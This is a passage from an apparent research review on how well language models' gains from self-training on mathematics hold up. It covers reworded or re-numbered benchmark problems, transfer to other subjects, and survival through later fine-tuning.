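Most of the gains above appeared on tests that closely resemble the training questions. These gains may vanish when the problems use different numbers, the subject changes or the model is later trained on something else. Researchers have tested all three cases, but often with models that learned from another model's solutions, and those results may not hold for models that learn from their own.

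### New versions of the same test

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a high GSM8K score came from familiarity with GSM8K. They had people write 1,205 new problems of the same kind. Other people who were shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy at almost every model size. Models that gave the GSM8K text a higher probability tended to lose more, which suggests that it was in their training data. The strongest models of the time lost almost nothing. Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, so familiarity explained only part of its score.

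Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the centre of the scores on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Adding a clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer cut scores by up to 65%. The researchers hypothesised that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

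Later work weakens that conclusion. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty. Only eight models showed a significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, which was enough to explain the change for four of the eight. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a Python function and a computer did the arithmetic.

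The other 12 models may still have been affected. With only 100 original problems, a score of 85% has a sampling error of about 3.6 points, so the retest could easily miss a real drop of a few points. The small sample also weakens the finding for 21 of the 25 models, because all 25 answered the same 100 problems. If those happened to be easier than their variants, every model would seem to get worse.

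Recent models do well on new versions of GSM8K problems but not on new versions of famous competition problems. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 turn each problem into a small program with a wording template, a generator that picks new values, and code that computes the answer. The researchers used only programs that reproduced the original answer. Experts solved the 220 competition problems in the new set and found no errors. The table gives the average score of 16 models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

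| Test | Original problems | Fresh versions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.85 | 95.20 | +0.35 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.34 | 57.30 | −1.04 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.21 | 72.13 | −7.08 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.46 | 70.25 | −14.21 |

All 16 models did worse on the fresh versions of both AIME tests. The best explanation is that the models were familiar with the original problems, although only the developers could confirm this by searching their training data. Scores fell half as much on AIME 2025 as on AIME 2024, after edits of similar size, and the 2025 problems have been public for a shorter time. Fresh numbers could also make the problems harder, since competition authors choose numbers that work out neatly, but scores hardly changed when the same process was applied to Beyond-AIME, which is at least as hard and much less widely known. In one failure, a model reused a list of cases from the original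 solution that stops at four, although the new numbers required a longer list.

Several self-training experiments used AIME 2024 as a main test, so leaked questions may have inflated their gains too, as with Qwen2.5 on MATH500.

Rewriting easy problems can also lower scores if it changes more than names and numbers. *GSM-SEM* (2026) rewrites GSM8K problems but keeps the calculation and answer. This lowered scores by 3.6% on average for GPT models, 4.3% for Gemini and 4.8% for Llama, and models that reason at length did only slightly better. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), stronger models handled most changes to the format and wording of the 100 GSM-Symbolic problems but did badly on questions with impossible premises. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) rewrote problems from the Putnam,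 a university competition. Across 18 models, accuracy fell with every kind of rewrite, and fell most when the rewrite changed more than the surface of the problem.

All these studies tested finished models that had been trained in many ways, so the results don't show what self-training contributed. The closest evidence comes from Li, Zhu and colleagues, who found that a gain from training on a stronger model's solutions remained when the problems were paraphrased.

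*Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) found less encouraging results from generated data on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models with little prior training improved on MNLI, the test that the generated data imitated. On HANS, which tests whether models rely on words shared by the two sentences, training on the original data usually helped more or hurt less than generated data. The results varied a lot with the starting model, and the generated data were labelled sentence pairs, not worked solutions.

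*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) takes problems that a model always solves and rewrites each one in several ways. It counts the model's success on a problem as robust if no rewrite lowers accuracy by more than 10 points, and as spurious if any rewrite lowers it by 25 points or more. Researchers could apply this rule to the problems that a model newly solves after self-training, to find out how many of those successes depend on the original wording.

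### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems and tested them on other subjects. They fine-tuned one copy on solutions with right answers from the larger Qwen3-32B, and trained another with GRPO on its own solutions.

| Test | Before training | Fine-tuned on Qwen3-32B's solutions | Reinforcement learning on own solutions |
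|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medicine (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
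| Spotting made-up facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The copy trained by reinforcement learning improved on every test, while the fine-tuned copy got worse on programming, medicine and all four tests that need little reasoning. Some of those losses probably come from changes in the form of the answers. HaluEval requires a yes-or-no answer, so random guessing would score about 50%, and the fine-tuned copy's score of 2.3% probably means it stopped giving its answer in a readable form. The jump on the planning test also seems to come from form, because the untrained model seems to have seldom answered in the right one. On the other three reasoning tests, the fine-tuned copy's average rose only from 36.6% to 37.5%, while the reinforcement learning copy's average reached 46.2%.

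The experiment changed both the training method and the source of the solutions. Huan and colleagues did not fine-tune another copy of Qwen3-14B on its own correct solutions, which would have shown which change mattered.

They attribute the losses to drift in the model's internal representations. At each layer, a model turns its input into long lists of numbers called hidden states. The researchers reduced these to the two dimensions in which they vary most and measured how far their average position moved during training. On mathematics, it moved 19.2 units in the fine-tuned copy and 8.5 in the other copy. But the distance does not predict the loss. On the tests that need little reasoning, where the scores differ most, it was almost the same for the two copies, 38.2 and 36.9, but their average scores were 21.1% and 53.2%. In another copy, fine-tuned on shorter solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote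 without its long reasoning, the distance was 113.7, yet that copy scored 29.0%, higher than the first fine-tuned copy.

Changes in the output match the losses more closely. When asked to write a resignation email in a set format, the fine-tuned copy used 158 tokens that ranked differently in the original model, including many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively". The copy trained by reinforcement learning used 14 such tokens. Fine-tuning had apparently led the model to write an email as if it were working through a hard mathematics problem. This is still a correlation, since no experiment tested whether preventing these changes would remove the losses.

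Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, found smaller losses with short solutions. They trained Mistral-7B on general conversations, alone or mixed with MetaMath, the mathematics set generated by GPT-3.5-Turbo. The mixture raised the GSM8K score from 40.7% to 72.4%. On eight tests of logic, science, common sense and other reasoning, it lowered six scores by 1.4 to 2.9 points and raised the other two slightly. A version trained on solutions that include program code did worse on the same six tests, by up to 4.9 points. Most of these drops are small enough to be noise. Both versions were also compared with the same baseline, so a baseline score that was high by chance would make both look worse.

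Zhou and colleagues attribute the losses to limited overlap between the types of questions in the training sets and the tests. They converted the questions in each training set and test into vectors and plotted them. MetaMath's questions clustered around the mathematics tests, while the questions and texts in two broader collections, which had given better results elsewhere, covered more of the other tests. This evidence is only a plot, and the study's other results suggest that overlap is not the full explanation. Training Mistral-7B on three sets with more varied questions did not bring broad gains either. LIMO, a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct trained on 817 mathematics problems with long solutions, beat the original model on every general test.

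The table compares LIMO with s1.1, which was trained on 1,000 mostly mathematical problems with long solutions, and with a version of s1.1 trained on solutions that GPT-4o had shortened to about 419 tokens.

| Test | Before training | LIMO | s1.1 | s1.1, shortened solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (LogiQA) | 65.4 | 73.1 | 73.9 | 59.6 |
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 26.4 | 44.5 | 37.0 | 21.1 |
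| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 50.0 | 55.1 | 60.6 | 53.5 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 93.3 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 80.6 |
| Predicting what code does (CRUX) | 69.3 | 77.5 | 65.9 | 52.1 |
| Python tasks (HumanEval) | 87.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 85.4 |

When trained on shortened solutions to the same questions, the model scored below the original on five of the six tests. The habit of reasoning for longer is probably what carried over. LIMO used about 2,300 tokens per LogiQA question, compared with 414 before training. That habit helps on logic puzzles but can hurt where a short answer is enough, and Huan and colleagues' fine-tuned copy lost most on such tasks. Their copy also trained on far more mathematics and started from a model without instruction training, so its other habits were easier to disrupt.

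Training on a single subject can do far more damage to performance on others. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on millions of solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, using either only mathematics or only programming. The 14-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 92.5% on MATH500 and 0.0% on LiveCodeBench version 5. The programming model scored 60.3% on LiveCodeBench and 0.1% on MATH500, where it solved 0.7% of problems when given five attempts at each.

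These zeros do not show that the models forgot the other subject. On MATH500, the untrained model scored 13.6% when the grader required the answer in a box and 56.5% when it also accepted answers elsewhere. Hassid and colleagues did not report the trained models' scores under the looser rule. The programming models may have answered with blocks of code, as Llama often did after simple self-distillation.

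Hassid and colleagues also gave the same training to models that started from random weights, which had no existing abilities to bring out. The 14-billion-parameter versions reached 79.2% on MATH500 and 51.0% on LiveCodeBench. Training on a stronger model's solutions can therefore create an ability, though the ability did not carry over to the other subject.

Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts again transferred better in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026). After small models trained on puzzles that a program had generated from rules, such as questions about invented families, they improved on five sets of realistic questions that require combining several facts. To check whether the models had only learned the answer format, the researchers also trained them with a reward given only for using the right format. The Qwen3 models and a small Phi-4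 model gained nothing from that.

The losses in these experiments came from fine-tuning on another model's solutions. Fine-tuning a model on its own solutions has mostly done less harm. PaLM-540B gained slightly on the tasks least like its training questions, and the larger models trained on their own programs barely changed on other tests. Chandra and colleagues' idea of distribution match would explain the difference, but the studies also differ in model, subject and amount of training, and none compares the two sources of solutions with everything else held fixed.

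### After another round of training

Developers often train a model further after teaching it to reason, for example to follow everyday instructions. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, tested whether the gains from self-training survive this. He trained three copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems, for the same number of steps. The first copy was trained on 579 solutions, about eight times each. The second was trained on 4,480 solutions to different problems, once each. The third was trained on the same 579 problems as the first, equally often, but with a new correct solution each time.

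The training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Sheikh then continued training the same adapter on instructions or puzzles that don't teach mathematics. The table gives scores on 221 MATH500 problems. For every score, a program started the model's reasoning, so the model always reasoned before answering.

| Stage | 579 solutions, repeated | 4,480 solutions, once each | 579 problems, new solutions |
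|---|---|---|---|
| After self-training | 95.4 | 94.6 | 94.6 |
| After one pass through 8,544 instructions | 86.0 | 94.8 | 95.0 |
| After 20 larger steps on instructions | 59.3 | 94.7 | 94.9 |
| After 20 larger steps on puzzles with bare answers | 22.5 | 94.8 | 94.2 |

Only the copy trained repeatedly on the same solutions broke down. The third copy was trained on the same few problems and lost nothing, so repeating the texts caused the damage, not the small number of problems. The pattern was the same in two more runs and with solutions by gpt-oss-120b, a stronger model, where the repeated copy fell to 33.7% after instruction training with larger steps. The size of the gap varied widely across runs on the model's own solutions, with the repeated copy losing between 12.6 and 61.1 points more than the once-trained copy at that stage.

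Five steps of reasoning training recovered 98% of the accuracy lost to the larger steps of instruction training. Twenty steps on reasoning about everyday requests, with almost no mathematics, worked equally well. The instruction training had therefore suppressed the reasoning without erasing it.

It is less clear that the other two copies kept what self-training had taught them. The untrained model already scored 94.7% when a program started its reasoning for it, so there was almost no accuracy to gain. Self-training instead raised the share of answers in which the model reasoned without being made to, from 39% to 100%. After the larger steps on instructions, none of the 9-billion-parameter models that Sheikh checked still did this, although the once-trained copy kept the original model's ability in that test.

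Sheikh suggests that the adapter's structure amplifies the damage. An adapter adds the product of two small matrices, U and V, to a weight matrix. A training step that changes them by ΔU and ΔV changes the product by about

U·ΔV + ΔU·V,

so the same step moves the model further when U and V are already large. Repetition had made U about twice as large as in the once-trained copy. After five of the larger steps on instructions, the weights had moved 0.80% in the repeated copy and 0.33% in the once-trained one. Merging the adapter into the model and starting a new one protected the repeated copy during the ordinary pass through the instructions. After the larger steps, it still lost 9.4 points more than the once-trained copy, so the adapter cannot be the whole cause.

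To test whether drift in the output could explain the damage, Sheikh also trained another copy on solutions sampled at temperature 0.5. Its outputs drifted three-quarters as far from the original model's as the repeated copy's did, but it lost less than two points more than the once-trained copy in either of the harsher stages. Drift of that size therefore does not make a model fragile by itself, which is another reason to doubt that drift generally explains lost abilities.

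Simple self-distillation used each program about eight times, as often as Sheikh's repeated copy, while SePT wrote new solutions for every pass. If Sheikh's result extends to code, which Sheikh did not test, a model trained with simple self-distillation is more vulnerable to damage from later training than one trained with SePT. Mixing some of the old solutions into the later training data reduces the damage. When they made up 6.25% of that data, the repeated copy scored 91.5% instead of 59.3% after the larger steps on instructions.

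Gains can also fade while the same training continues. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on text the model had written without a prompt. The model's scores on reasoning, mathematics and code rose, but the gains were temporary and depended on the model. Training on ordinary text from a public collection produced no such gains.

Sheikh's results are for an ability the model already had, and a newly learned ability may be less durable. He taught the same model to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7, a task it solved 0.2% of the time, using worked solutions generated by a program. The copy that saw many solutions once reached 66.3%, compared with 37.9% for the copy that repeated a few. The 20 larger steps on instructions then wiped out the skill in all three copies. In a gentler stage, the third copy, which had seen new solutions to the same problems,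 lost the most skill.
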